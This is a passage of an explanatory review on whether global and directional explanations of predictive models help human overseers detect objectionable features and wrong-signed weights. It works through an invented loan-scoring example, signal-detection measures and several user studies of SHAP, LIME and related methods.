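# Do global and directional explanations help people detect biased or flawed AI reasoning?

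## What people have to detect, what explanations show, and how detection is measured

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is a field of research that tries to help people understand how AI systems work. Much of it deals with predictive models, which turn facts about a case, called features, into a score or a category, such as how likely an applicant is to repay a loan or whether an X-ray shows a fracture. Developers fit most of these models to records of past cases, and a model can pick up patterns from those records that its owners would reject if they knew of them. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) cites a model for hip fractures that relied on the type of scanner used to take each image.

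Human oversight is one safeguard against such faults, and some places require it by law. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) note in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk systems. In their account, overseers can intervene only if they understand enough to recognise when action is needed and have the power to take it. Developers offer explanations largely to provide that understanding.

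Critical AI competences are the abilities a person needs to judge an AI system. The two that matter most here are noticing that a model uses a feature it should not use and noticing that it uses an appropriate feature in the wrong way. A loan officer who supervises a scoring system may need both, as may an applicant the system has turned down. Whether explanations help is hard to establish because "explanation" covers very different displays and "help" can mean anything from feeling that one understands the system to catching a fault.

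### Four things a person might notice

A small invented model makes the terms concrete. A lender scores each applicant like this:

score = 40 + 20 (high income) + 10 (missed payment) − 16 (over 60)

Half of the applicants have a high income, 20% have missed a payment and 25% are over 60, so the mean score is 40 + 10 + 2 − 4 = 48. The features are independent, so knowing an applicant's age doesn't help predict their income or payment history. The lender approves anyone who scores 45 or more.

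Age is the objectionable feature. An input is objectionable if the model should not use it, because the law or ordinary fairness protects it, because it stands in for something protected, or because it is irrelevant to the task. A lender has good reason to consider missed payments, but they should lower the score, and the model's plus sign makes them raise it. This is flawed reasoning, which means using a legitimate input in the wrong way, with either the wrong sign or an absurd weight. Because of these two faults, the lender refuses an applicant over 60 with a high income and a clean record, who scores 44. If she had missed a payment, she would have scored 54 and got the loan.

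If she would have repaid, the refusal is also a wrong output, meaning an error about a particular case. The lender's decisions also produce unequal results between age groups. Applicants aged 60 or under need either a high income or a missed payment to reach 45, and 60% of them have one or the other. Applicants over 60 need both, and 10% of them have both. Nobody can see that gap from one refusal letter. Gaube and colleagues therefore assign group fairness monitoring to a layer of oversight that works on aggregate data over days or weeks.

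A model can reason wrongly and still give the right output. For example, a 40-year-old with a high income and a missed payment scores 70, gets the loan and repays it. The output would also have been right with the correct sign, so checking outputs in cases like hers would not reveal the fault. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (Weld, 2018) describes the best-known real case, a model that predicted the risk of dying from pneumonia. A history of asthma lowered the predicted risk, probably because asthma patients usually get prompt and aggressive treatment for lung problems. The model was highly accurate on test data, yet it would have badly underestimated the danger to an asthma patient who had not had that care. Weld writes that people need to establish whether an AI is "right for the right reasons".

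Conversely, a model with sound reasoning will sometimes make wrong predictions about people, because people lose jobs and fall ill. A model can also produce unequal results without using any objectionable feature. If older applicants in the example had earned less on average, a score based only on income would have favoured younger ones.

Researchers must decide what counts as a fault before they can test whether people find it. A wrong output can, in principle, be checked against the outcome, such as whether a borrower repaid. Unfairness is harder to define, and Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) argue in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* that researchers who study its detection must first choose a standard. Approval rates of 60% and 10% for two groups violate a standard of equal approval, but checking for equal error rates would require knowing who would have repaid. Whether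 a feature is objectionable also depends on how it is used. Age was one of the inputs of the pneumonia model, and no physician would want to leave it out. When participants in an experiment do not object to a feature, they may have overlooked it, or they may have noticed it and disagreed with the researchers that it was a fault.

### Scope and direction

An explanation's scope is the range of cases it covers. A global explanation describes how the model behaves across all cases, while a local explanation describes why the model gave one particular output. Explanations of either scope can be directional, meaning they show whether a feature value raises or lowers the prediction. A nondirectional importance score shows only how much a feature matters. The table gives an example of each combination of scope and direction from the loan model. The local examples concern the applicant over 60 with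 a high income and no missed payments.

| | Direction shown | Direction not shown |
|---|---|---|
| Global | High income adds 20 points, a missed payment adds 10, being over 60 takes off 16 | Size of each feature's effect: income 20, age 16, missed payments 10 |
| Local | For this applicant, high income added 20 points and age took off 16 | For this applicant, income mattered most and age came second |

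Of the four displays only the global directional one exposes both faults. The global list of sizes does reveal that age plays a part. But its entry for missed payments looks entirely proper, since a lender should care about them, and a reader who fills in the missing sign from common sense will fill in a minus. The local directional display puts the age penalty in plain view and leaves out missed payments, because this applicant has none. For a 30-year-old with a clean record it would mention neither. (Some local methods also credit features that are absent. Shapley values, for instance, divide the gap between one applicant's score and the mean of 48 among all the features.)

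So far, this argument covers only what information the explanations show. It gives a reason to expect that people will detect more flaws with global and directional explanations, but it doesn't establish that they will. Readers may skim a list, misread a sign, or see a plus beside "missed payment" and invent a reason for it.

### Interpretable models and accounts of opaque ones

The loan score is an interpretable model, which means people can read the model's own rules or weights. Short rule lists, small decision trees, and additive models, which add up a separate contribution from each feature, are also interpretable. Weld's practical criterion for intelligibility is that a person should be able to predict how a change to a feature will change the output. Weights easily meet this criterion because their sign and size show the direction and amount of the change.

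Nobody can read a large neural network in that way, so researchers have developed post-hoc explanations for such models, which a separate method produces after training. Many of these methods assign each feature a share of the credit for an output. For an image, the result is typically a heatmap, which colours the regions the method marks as important.

The difference matters because a post-hoc explanation can be wrong about the model. Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the model computes. A printout of the loan score's weights is perfectly faithful, since the weights are the model. A post-hoc summary of an opaque loan model might leave out age even though the model uses it, and then even an attentive reader could not detect the use of age from the summary. Weld calls this a central conundrum: how can a user know that the simpler account does not conceal something important?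 Interpretable models avoid this problem, but they may predict less well than opaque models on some tasks, and they become unreadable as they grow. The pneumonia model had 56 components, each with its own graph or map. Leslie (2019), in *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety*, a guide for British public bodies, advises project teams to use standard interpretable techniques when possible and gives separate guidance for "black box" systems.

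Interpretability is independent of scope and direction, though the three often vary together. A lender could publish every weight of the loan score or only the lines that apply to one customer, and post-hoc methods can likewise explain a whole model or a single case. An experiment that compares a full list of signed weights with a heatmap for a single case therefore changes all three at once, and any of them could cause a difference in detection.

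### Hits, false alarms and d′

To separate detection from suspicion, researchers must show people sound models as well as flawed ones. A sound version of the loan score, for example, would drop age and subtract 10 points for a missed payment. Suppose researchers show only the flawed version, with an explanation attached, to a hundred people, and eighty call it unacceptable. Those eighty might have objected to any lending model once they saw it laid out in points. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) warns that explanations can produce misplaced distrust as readily as misplaced trust, especially when they are complex or irrelevant.

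An experiment that includes both flawed and sound models yields two measures. The hit rate is the share of flawed models that people call flawed, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound models that they call flawed. The terms come from signal detection theory, which psychologists and engineers use to study how well people or machines distinguish a signal, such as an unusual shadow on a scan, from noise.

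*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) shows that the hit rate alone can mislead, although the overseers in the study were language models, not people. Five language models reviewed restaurant recommendations, some of which contained a planted error, along with accounts of how the recommending assistant had checked its work. As the accounts became more detailed, the pooled hit rate stayed above 99%, but the most susceptible overseer's rejections of correct recommendations rose from 58% to 96%. If the study had used only faulty recommendations, that overseer would have looked nearly perfect even though it rejected almost everything.

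Adebayo and colleagues used the same safeguard in their study of image models. They planted a meaningless signal, such as a hospital tag, in the training images for one category. They classed a model as faulty if adding the signal to a new image changed the prediction to that category more than 85% of the time, and as normal if this happened less than 10% of the time. They then compared explanations of the two kinds of model and found that heatmap methods could highlight the planted signal even when the model did not rely on it, so a false alarm can come from the explanation itself rather than from human misjudgment.

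Any display might make participants look more carefully, whatever it contains, so another control is to show some participants explanations that carry no information about the model. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports experiments with 1,150 online participants in which one group saw uninformative highlights. That group was worse at predicting the model's decisions than people who saw no explanation.

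The usual way to combine hits and false alarms into one figure is d′, pronounced "d prime":

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. If people call sound and flawed models flawed equally often, the two terms cancel and d′ is 0, which means they cannot tell the two kinds of model apart, whether that shared rate is high or low.

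In an invented example, one group sees explanation A and flags 80% of flawed models and 60% of sound ones. Since z(80%) is 0.84 and z(60%) is 0.25, its d′ is about 0.59. A second group sees explanation B and flags 60% of flawed models and 20% of sound ones, so its d′ is 0.25 − (−0.84), or about 1.09. The hit rate is higher with A, but people distinguish flawed models from sound ones better with B, so a researcher who reported only hit rates would recommend the wrong explanation.

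A does make people more willing to object. Signal detection theory calls the threshold at which a person objects the criterion. A common measure of it, c, is minus the average of the two z values, and a negative c means a lean towards objecting. It is about −0.55 for A and +0.29 for B. A lean in either direction need not be a mistake. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) sets out the standard result that the best threshold depends on how good or bad each outcome is. An auditor who can easily order a second check should object on weaker evidence than a clerk whose every objection halts a hundred loans. But an employer can shift people's threshold with a one-line instruction, and hardly needs an explanation to do so.

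Studies of AI reasoning give little basis for judging what counts as a high d′. *Visual Indicators to Increase the Detection of Linguistic Media Bias* (2026) offers a rough comparison from another field. When people marked biased words in news text, their average d′ was 1.08, which is above chance but limited. They were better at avoiding false positives than at finding all the biased words.

Two practical problems affect how far a reported d′ can be trusted. First, when a group flags every flawed model or no sound one, z is infinite, so researchers must adjust the rates away from 100% and 0% before calculating d′. The size of that adjustment can matter when each person completes only a few trials. Second, a hit can be lucky. Someone may reject the loan score because it ignores savings, yet be counted as having caught the age penalty in a yes-or-no tally. Chen and colleagues therefore recorded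 "right-reason hits", rejections that named the requirement actually violated. This check is nearly indispensable in tests of critical AI competences, because people must identify the bad feature or the bad sign, which takes more than a general sense of unease.

### A worked case from 2024

*Study on the Helpfulness of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Labarta, Kulicheva and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey completed in 2022, in which 139 participants judged whether image classifiers had labelled pictures correctly. Participants saw each picture with its true label and one explanation, but not the classifier's answer. Five of the six explanation methods produced heatmaps, and the sixth gave confidence scores, which show how strongly the classifier favoured its top guesses. Half of the classifier's answers were wrong, so guessing would yield 50% accuracy.

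SHAP, a heatmap method based on Shapley values, had the highest specificity of the six methods (78.1%) and the lowest sensitivity (33.5%). (A figure caption in the paper swaps the two, but the text and the results table agree on this order.) Labarta and colleagues count a correct model answer as the "positive" case, so their specificity is the share of wrong answers that participants recognised as wrong. If a wrong answer is treated as the signal instead, SHAP has 78.1% hits and 66.5% false alarms. This report's table converts the figures for every method in the same way. The d′ values are calculated from the published group averages and are approximate, because each participant judged only four pictures per method.

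| Explanation | Hits: wrong answers called wrong | False alarms: right answers called wrong | Accuracy | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence scores | 64.4% | 24.8% | 69.8% | 1.05 |
| GradCAM | 42.1% | 21.6% | 60.3% | 0.59 |
| LRP | 41.7% | 25.2% | 58.3% | 0.46 |
| SHAP | 78.1% | 66.5% | 55.8% | 0.35 |
| LIME | 50.0% | 41.0% | 54.5% | 0.23 |
| Integrated Gradients | 50.4% | 43.9% | 53.2% | 0.16 |

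Labarta and colleagues conclude that SHAP did most to enable users to question an AI's decision, which is true if we count only the errors users caught. But people who saw SHAP heatmaps called the classifier wrong on about 72% of all pictures, including ones it had classified correctly, and most of their apparent vigilance was this general tendency to say "wrong". GradCAM users caught far fewer errors but were somewhat better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

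Confidence scores, which performed best in the table, contain no information about features. They helped people find wrong outputs, but they could never reveal that a model relies on age. Labarta and colleagues discuss the opposite problem, in which a classifier correctly labelled a photograph of a horse because of a photographer's tag in the corner. A participant who saw the tag highlighted in the heatmap might well answer that the classifier had got it wrong. The scoring would count this answer as an error, even though the participant had shown the skill needed to judge the model. To measure whether people detect flawed reasoning, researchers have to ask them about the reasoning.

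### Feeling informed and being able to show it

Many studies ask participants how well they understood instead of measuring hits or false alarms. *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (2023) distinguishes subjective understanding, which is how well people think they have understood, from objective understanding, which is what they have actually grasped. A questionnaire can measure subjective understanding, but objective understanding requires a test. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, describes the typical test, which researchers call simulation, in which participants predict the model's output for a new case.

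People's ratings of an explanation can differ widely from how much they learn from it. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) gave some participants useful explanations and others "placebic" ones, which have the form of an explanation but no content. Participants rated the two as equally satisfying, but those with useful explanations did significantly better on tests of what they had learned. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) reports that explanations written by a language model raised perceived understanding of charts from 3.61 to 3.96 on a five-point scale, and perceived trust from 3.76 to 4.01. These ratings measure perceptions, so they don't show how much people learned, if anything.

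Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, measured both kinds of understanding in the same 200 people. Participants learned to predict how a simulated AI would sort line graphs, using highlights on the part of each graph that supposedly determined the AI's decision. The researchers set the faithfulness of the highlights at 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. Participants predicted less accurately at 70% and 55% than at 100%, while the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Their ratings of their own understanding tracked their test scores only when the highlights were fully correct. This is a problem for studies that rely on questionnaires, because users of post-hoc explanations generally cannot tell how faithful those explanations are.

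Baer and colleagues also found, in an exploratory analysis, that some participants predicted the AI's decisions accurately but described the wrong pattern when asked what it had used. Simulation is a better measure than self-report, but people can score well on it without detecting a model's faults, which is the skill that matters for critical AI competences. For example, someone who believes that the loan model approves every applicant with a high income and refuses everyone else will predict 82.5% of its decisions correctly while knowing nothing about its two faults, which involve age and missed payments.

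Experiments also show that people can understand a model better without getting better at catching its mistakes. In *Why not both?* (2023), participants who had seen explanations answered more questions about the model correctly and were better at simulating it than those who had seen only its predictions, but they were no better at spotting erroneous predictions. More recent experiments try to measure noticing directly. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) had people judge eight bar exam candidates with help from a biased model, then coded their written comments on the model's performance and fairness for any sign that they had noticed discrimination by race or gender. Free text lets people identify the fault without the hint that a checkbox labeled "race" would give them, but it undercounts those who noticed and didn't write it down.

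Few papers on explainable AI report any tests with people. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched Scopus, a large database of research literature, and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI from the past decade. Only 253 had terms in the title or abstract that suggested human testing. Three raters read these papers, excluded 16 as off topic, and found that 128 had run some evaluation with people, or 0.7% of the 18,254. A news story from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where the team works, reports 126 instead of 128.

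The percentage is probably too low. The search required phrases such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment" but did not include "user study", the term many researchers would use. An earlier survey of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, which Suh and colleagues cite, found that one in five evaluated its method with users. Suh and colleagues respond to concerns about precision that even a tenfold error would leave the figure at only 7%. Their criticisms of quality are harder to dismiss because they concern papers that did test with people. Of those 128 papers, 13 never reported how many participants they had, and many of the evaluations amounted to a yes-or-no question about whether participants found the method explainable.

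## Explaining one case or the whole model

People who work with an AI system often see only local explanations. A loan officer, for example, reads why the model scored one applicant as it did, and has to infer the model's general behaviour from a series of such cases. How well this works depends partly on the explanation method, because a local method can describe a case correctly and still leave a fault hard to see.

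### Dividing up a single score

SHAP, one of the most widely used local methods, divides the difference between an applicant's score and the mean score among the model's features. It does this with Shapley values, which game theorists use to divide a payoff among players who earned it together.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) describe the calculation in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. For any set of features S, v(S) is the average score when the features in S take the applicant's values and the rest vary as they do in the population. A feature's Shapley value is a weighted average of how much v(S) changes when that feature is added to S, taken over all possible sets of the other features. This is the same as revealing the features one at a time in every possible order and averaging the change in v(S) when that feature is revealed.

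Consider a younger loan applicant with a high income and a clean record. Before we know anything about her, her expected score is the mean, 48. Learning her income raises it to 58, learning that she has missed no payments lowers it to 56, and learning that she is not over 60 raises it to 60. The loan score is additive, so each step has the same size in any order, and the Shapley value reduces to:

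Shapley value = weight × (applicant's value − average value)

| Feature | Weight | Applicant's value | Average value | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income | +20 | 1 | 0.5 | +10 |
| Missed payment | +10 | 0 | 0.2 | −2 |
| Over 60 | −16 | 0 | 0.25 | +4 |

The explanation shows "missed payments −2" for an applicant who has never missed one. The model's faulty plus sign adds points for missed payments. The average applicant gets 2 points this way and she gets none, so her clean record lowered her score. A reader could mistake the line for a lender's usual penalty for missed payments. Similarly, she gained the 4 points in "over 60 +4" by being younger, but the line could be mistaken for a bonus for older people. Labels that include the applicant's value, such as "no missed payments: −2", make both lines easier to read.

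Some displays would hide the −2. *Evaluation of Human-Understandability of Global Model Explanations using Decision Tree* (Sivaprasad, Reiter and colleagues, 2023), a study of heart disease predictions, listed only the features with SHAP scores above zero. Under that rule, a display would show this applicant's income and age but omit her payment record.

The shortcut formula assumes that the features are independent and that their effects add up. If older applicants tended to earn less, the result would depend on how the software fills in the features it has not yet revealed. One version of SHAP varies them as they vary among similar people. It can attribute an effect to age even in a model that ignores age, because learning someone's age changes the income we expect. The version that Günther and colleagues describe as the usual one in practice varies the unrevealed features independently,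 which avoids this false alarm.

Interactions cause a different problem. Suppose the lender took 16 points only from applicants over 60 with high incomes. For such an applicant, revealing age lowers the score by 6 points if it comes before income and 12 points if it comes after, so SHAP averages these to −9 for age and takes another 5 points off income's contribution. The sum is right, but the reader cannot see that the penalty falls only on high earners.

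### How many cases a reviewer has to see

If the same applicant had missed a payment, the line for missed payments would have shown 10 × (1 − 0.2) = +8. A reviewer needs to see this explanation, because adding 8 points for a missed payment is hard to mistake for sound lending.

Only 20% of applicants have missed a payment. If a reviewer opens n explanations at random, the chance that at least one concerns such an applicant is 1 − 0.8ⁿ, which is 49% for three explanations and 89% for ten. But if a fault shows clearly in only one applicant in a hundred, the chance of seeing such a case in ten explanations is less than 10%, and a reviewer would need to open 299 for a 95% chance.

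Reviewers who rely on local explanations should therefore choose which cases to examine rather than take them as they arrive. They could look for at least one applicant with each value of each feature, or for pairs who differ in only one feature. An applicant who sees only her own explanation cannot choose cases this way.

The other common local method is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations). The software makes many altered copies of the case and records the model's output for each one. It then fits a simple model to the results, usually a weighted sum, counting the copies closest to the original most heavily. The weights of that sum are the explanation. Günther and colleagues note that LIME recovers the true coefficients when the model is linear. For the loan score, it would show that a missed payment adds 10 points compared with a clean record, even for an applicant who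 has never missed one. For a more complicated model, the weights hold only near the case being explained. Local methods are also sensitive to their settings, and different methods often give different explanations of the same case.

### From one case to the model

A reader could work out the fault from the −2 if she knew that the model is additive and that 20% of applicants have missed a payment. She would solve −2 = weight × (0 − 0.2), which gives a weight of +10 for every applicant. If she didn't know that the model is additive, she couldn't rule out that the −2 comes from this applicant's particular combination of features.

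Günther and colleagues turn this dependence on background knowledge into a general theory. They start with all the models a reader considers possible and keep those that would give the same output for the case. They then narrow these to the models that would also give the same explanation. They call the explanation informative if this second step makes the set less complex, where complexity is roughly how well the set could fit random labels.

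Their simplest example is a straight-line function. Its value and slope at one point determine the whole line, so an explanation that reports the slope is informative. If the function may also have tiny, steep wiggles, the slope at one point could be due entirely to a wiggle, so the reader can't infer the overall direction from it. They prove that SHAP explanations are likewise uninformative for decision trees in general, though they are informative for shallow ones. They advise developers to disclose how simple or robust the model is, or to state the region around the case where the explanation holds.

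This theory describes what a reader could in principle infer about the whole model, not what people actually infer. A local explanation can still be good evidence about the case it describes, and sometimes that is enough to establish a fault. In *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024), Bassan, Amir and Katz define a feature as globally redundant only if it is redundant for every possible input. One applicant whose refusal depended on her age is therefore enough to prove that the model uses age, while a hundred explanations in which age made no difference cannot prove that it doesn't. Bassan and colleagues also prove that identifying redundant features in decision trees and neural networks is computationally harder for a single case than for the whole model.

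### Experiments that compared local and global explanations

*Explaining Models* (Dodge, Liao and colleagues, 2019) reports the comparison that comes closest to a detection test. In September 2018, the researchers recruited 160 US workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Participants judged a model that predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend, based on their race, age, charge and criminal record. Half saw a model trained on raw data, in which being African American raised the predicted risk. The other half saw a model trained on data processed to reduce this bias, which changed the coefficient for race from 0.177 to −0.036. Each participant saw one of four styles of explanation.

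| Style | Scope | What participants read |
|---|---|---|
| Influence | Global | Plus and minus signs beside every feature value, such as one plus for African American and four for ages 18–29 |
| Demographic | Global | The share of past defendants with each feature value who reoffended |
| Sensitivity | Local | Any change to a single feature that would flip this prediction, such as a different race |
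| Case-based | Local | What happened to past defendants with the same features, for example that 6 out of 10 reoffended |

Each participant reviewed six defendants and rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed that the software had made its prediction fairly. For two of the six, changing only the defendant's race would have flipped the prediction. Dodge and colleagues call this case-specific unfairness, as opposed to the model-wide unfairness that comes from biased training data.

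Participants rated the raw-data model as less fair than the processed one (p = 0.03), and the two race-dependent predictions as less fair than the other four (p < 0.001). The gap between race-dependent and other predictions was larger with the local styles, though the overall test of that difference narrowly missed the usual threshold (p = 0.07). In a direct comparison, the gap was larger with sensitivity explanations than with the influence list (p = 0.02). Dodge and colleagues report no corresponding advantage for global styles in exposing the model-wide bias, but with only about 20 people for each combination of model and style, the study could easily have missed a modest one.

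Participants rated fairness and did not have to identify the fault. Their ratings are still more useful than most because the experiment included a less biased model and unaffected cases for comparison. But a third of the participants considered race a fair or neutral input, and this group did not rate the raw-data model as less fair. People who already trusted machine learning also tended to find the predictions even fairer after seeing a global explanation.

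The researchers' choice of cases also helped the local styles. They found only 23 race-dependent predictions in a test set of 1,056 defendants and deliberately showed two to every participant. Six defendants drawn at random would have included at least one only about 12% of the time. For the other defendants, a sensitivity explanation would not have mentioned race. The experiment shows that a revealing local explanation can work very well once someone sees it, but in ordinary use people would seldom see one.

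Sivaprasad and colleagues tested how well people understood a model with no planted fault. They analysed responses from 49 people, who each saw several predictions of heart disease risk from small decision trees. The local explanation gave the one rule that applied to the patient. The global explanation listed every rule that led to a high-risk prediction and pointed out which one applied to the patient. Participants then ticked the features they thought affected the model's predictions.

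Participants made more errors after global explanations. On the simpler trees they got 19% of the features wrong, compared with 7% after local explanations, and on the harder trees 30% compared with 13%. Yet they rated the two kinds as about equally understandable, and many preferred the global version. The test was not quite even, because the correct answer after a local explanation was the handful of features in one rule, but after a global explanation it was every feature in the tree. Participants could have learned more about the model from the global list and still made more errors. The wording of the rules also led to omissions. When a rule used "even if" to introduce a feature that seemed to point the other way, around half or more of the participants left that feature out.

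*The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all* (Cau and Spano, 2025) combined data from two experiments in which a total of 242 people used AI advice to assess loan applications or job candidates. One group saw local feature explanations, which showed how much each feature contributed to the prediction, and the other saw what the paper calls model-centric explanations. When the AI was right, the odds of a correct decision were 46% higher with the local feature explanations. But a correct decision on those trials meant agreeing with the AI, so the result could reflect greater compliance as easily as better judgment.

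Trials in which the AI was wrong are more relevant to oversight. Cau and Spano analysed 133 decisions in which the AI was wrong and its reported confidence was low, and found that the effect of explanation type depended on need for cognition, a personality trait that describes how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. Among people who scored low on it, 11% copied the wrong answer with local explanations and 28% with model-centric ones. The pattern was reversed among high scorers, at 24% and 17%. These percentages are hard to reconcile with the regression table, whose coefficients imply that low scorers in the hiring task copied the AI about 62% and 81% of the time, respectively. The direction of the effect is the same in both, but its size is uncertain.

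In the loan task, which supplied 146 of the 242 participants, the model-centric explanations were anchors, which Günther and colleagues class as local explanations. An anchor is a rule that covers the applicant, such as a range of incomes combined with a good credit history, and the model usually makes the same prediction for others who fit it. Most of the participants were therefore comparing two local formats, so the study provides less evidence about scope than its title suggests.

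None of the three comparisons measured how well people could identify a bad feature or a wrong sign. The best evidence for local explanations comes from fairness ratings in deliberately chosen cases, while global explanations appeared weak in a test that required more of the people who read them.

### Overestimating one's grasp of the model

Reviewers could try to get around the sampling problem by reading many local explanations side by side. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) tested a table of 16 loan requests, each with a predicted risk of default, on 40 participants supervised by a moderator and 107 unsupervised online workers. Red shading marked the entries that raised the predicted risk, according to their Shapley values, and blue shading marked those that lowered it. Participants could call up another 16 requests or enter an imaginary applicant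 to see the model's prediction.

The researchers expected an illusion of explanatory depth, which is people's tendency to believe they understand something, such as a bicycle or a tide, until someone asks them to explain it. The online participants rated their understanding of the model at 4.33 out of 7 before they saw any explanations and at 4.75 afterwards. They then described the model in writing and answered eight questions about its predictions, after which their average rating was still 4.63. It fell to 3.64 only when they saw their results. On average, they had answered 2.66 of the eight questions correctly, compared with the 1.86 expected from guessing. The supervised group spent more than twice as long exploring the table but did only slightly better, with 2.85 correct.

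If the invented lender used such a table, 16 random applicants would include someone with a missed payment 97% of the time. The participants had trouble combining what they saw. Six of them thought aloud, and they could follow individual explanations but struggled to tell which patterns held generally. Some remembered part of a pattern, such as self-employed people in rural areas being high risk, and objected that it made no sense, but missed that another feature, such as gender, also played a part. They correctly sensed that something was odd but could have misidentified the problem.

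Chromik and colleagues had no group with a global explanation, so they could not test whether one would have reduced the overconfidence. A poor test result might lower anyone's rating. Their model was also a random forest of 100 decision trees, which no short global list could have described completely. The study does show that people can feel they understand a whole model from a set of local explanations even when they can barely predict its output.

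### When one decision is the issue

Someone who wants to challenge a refusal may not need an explanation of the whole model. For example, the applicant over 60 with a high income and a clean record scored 44 when she needed 45. A sensitivity explanation like the one in Dodge and colleagues' experiment would show her that the lender would have approved her if she were younger, or if she had missed a payment. She could see that something is wrong without knowing the model's weights or averages, and she could use the sentence about her age directly in a complaint.

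Sensitivity explanations also improve a reviewer's odds of finding the wrong sign. Changing the missed-payments entry alone would flip the decision for half of all applicants, so three random explanations would reveal the wrong sign 87.5% of the time, compared with 49% for a telling Shapley value. But they reveal nothing about applicants far from the threshold. An applicant aged 60 or under with a high income and a missed payment scores 70, and no single change would get her refused. Her explanation would be blank, even though she benefited from both faults.

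Lawyers who specialise in automated decisions also see the appeal of local explanations. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues collected questionnaires from nine experts on the European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, and interviewed six experts afterwards. In the questionnaire, each expert took the role of legal adviser to a bank that had refused a customer credit. Each saw a global SHAP plot, which showed the average relevance of each feature, and two of three local explanations: a SHAP plot for the customer, a table of altered applications that would have succeeded, and a pair of rules, one for the refusal and one for an approval.

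The experts preferred the local explanations. They found that the global plot did little to help someone understand or contest the decision, mainly because it contained nothing about the customer. One expert could not see how to use it to build a coherent argument for someone's creditworthiness. These findings on global SHAP are not good evidence about global explanations in general. The experts were a small, hand-picked group judging what an average customer could do, and the plot showed only each feature's average relevance, which is much less informative than a full list of signed weights.

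The experts also largely considered the local SHAP plot inadequate for verifying that a decision was lawful and fair. They tended to say the same of the table of altered applications, another local explanation, although a small majority thought it could help a customer contest a refusal. One expert thought the table would please customers, who would learn how to improve their creditworthiness and apply again, but found that it did not help assess the risk of discrimination.

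## Showing which way a feature pushes the prediction

The global plot that the data protection experts found unhelpful ranked features by average relevance but did not show whether each one raised or lowered the prediction. Many developers depend on the same kind of ranking. *Summarize with Caution*, by Okeson, Caruana and colleagues, reports interviews from the summer of 2020 with ten experienced users of interpretability tools. All ten used such a ranking somewhere in their work, for example to check that the top features were the ones they expected. That check can catch a feature that does not belong in the model, but it will miss a legitimate feature that pushes the prediction in the wrong direction.

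### What the rankings measure

The usual ranking starts from the Shapley values of single cases. The software calculates them for every case in the training data, drops the minus signs and takes the average:

mean absolute Shapley value of feature j = (|φ₁ⱼ| + |φ₂ⱼ| + … + |φₙⱼ|) / n

Here φ₁ⱼ is the Shapley value of feature j for the first case, and n is the number of cases. In the invented loan model, the feature "missed payment" has a Shapley value of +8 for the 20% of applicants who have missed one and −2 for everyone else, so its average size is 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.2. The same calculation gives 10 for income and 6 for being over 60. If the lender corrected the sign for missed payments, its Shapley values would become −8 and +2, but the average size would still be 3.2, so the flawed and corrected models would have the same entry for this feature.

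Permutation importance is the other common measure. It requires cases with known outcomes. The software measures the model's error on those cases, shuffles one column so that each applicant gets somebody else's value, and measures the error again:

permutation importance of feature j = error after shuffling column j − error before

This measures how much the model's accuracy depends on a feature, which can differ greatly from how much the model's output depends on it. Suppose the lender later rates each borrower's repayment on the same scale as the score, and the error is the average squared difference between score and rating. The table below uses two invented sets of ratings. In the first, income has the same effect as in the model, a missed payment lowers the rating by 10 points, and age has no effect. In the second, the ratings follow the model's own formula, including its faults.

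| Feature | Mean absolute Shapley value | Permutation importance, first set | Permutation importance, second set |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income | 10 | 200 | 200 |
| Over 60 | 6 | 0 | 96 |
| Missed payment | 3.2 | −32 | 32 |

With the first set of ratings, the age penalty has an importance of zero. Age is unrelated to repayment in that set, so shuffling the column takes 16 points from different people but leaves the scores just as inaccurate. Someone who relied on this ranking could conclude that the model hardly uses age. But the figure for missed payments is a useful warning. It is negative because the model uses the column backwards and predicts better when the column is shuffled.

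When a model has a wrong sign, it usually learned it from its training records, and developers usually test the model on more records from the same source. The last column is therefore the realistic case, and there the importance of missed payments is positive and looks normal.

Readers can notice some faults from the size of each feature's effect, without seeing its sign. In *Explainability for Embedding AI*, Weber (2025) swapped the labels of two features in a housing dataset, longitude and number of households, for an experiment with LIME and SHAP. Latitude still ranked as important while longitude seemed to hardly matter, which makes little sense because the two together specify a location.

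An average also hides which cases a feature affects. Okeson and colleagues trained a model to predict who earned at least $50,000 a year. Capital gains ranked third by mean absolute Shapley value, but were among the top three features for only 20% of the people in the data. Weekly working hours had a much lower average (0.43 versus 0.73) but were in the top three for 34%.

The researchers then gave seven of the developers three extra rankings, based on the range of each feature's Shapley values, the same range without the extremes, and how often the feature was in the top three. The developers became less certain about what the model had learned. One of them followed up a surprising entry in a health dataset and found patients with unrealistic diastolic blood pressure readings below 20. But none of the four rankings shows the direction of a feature's effect. For the loan model, the range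 would be 20 for income, 16 for age and 10 for missed payments, whether each feature raised or lowered the prediction.

### Displays that keep the sign

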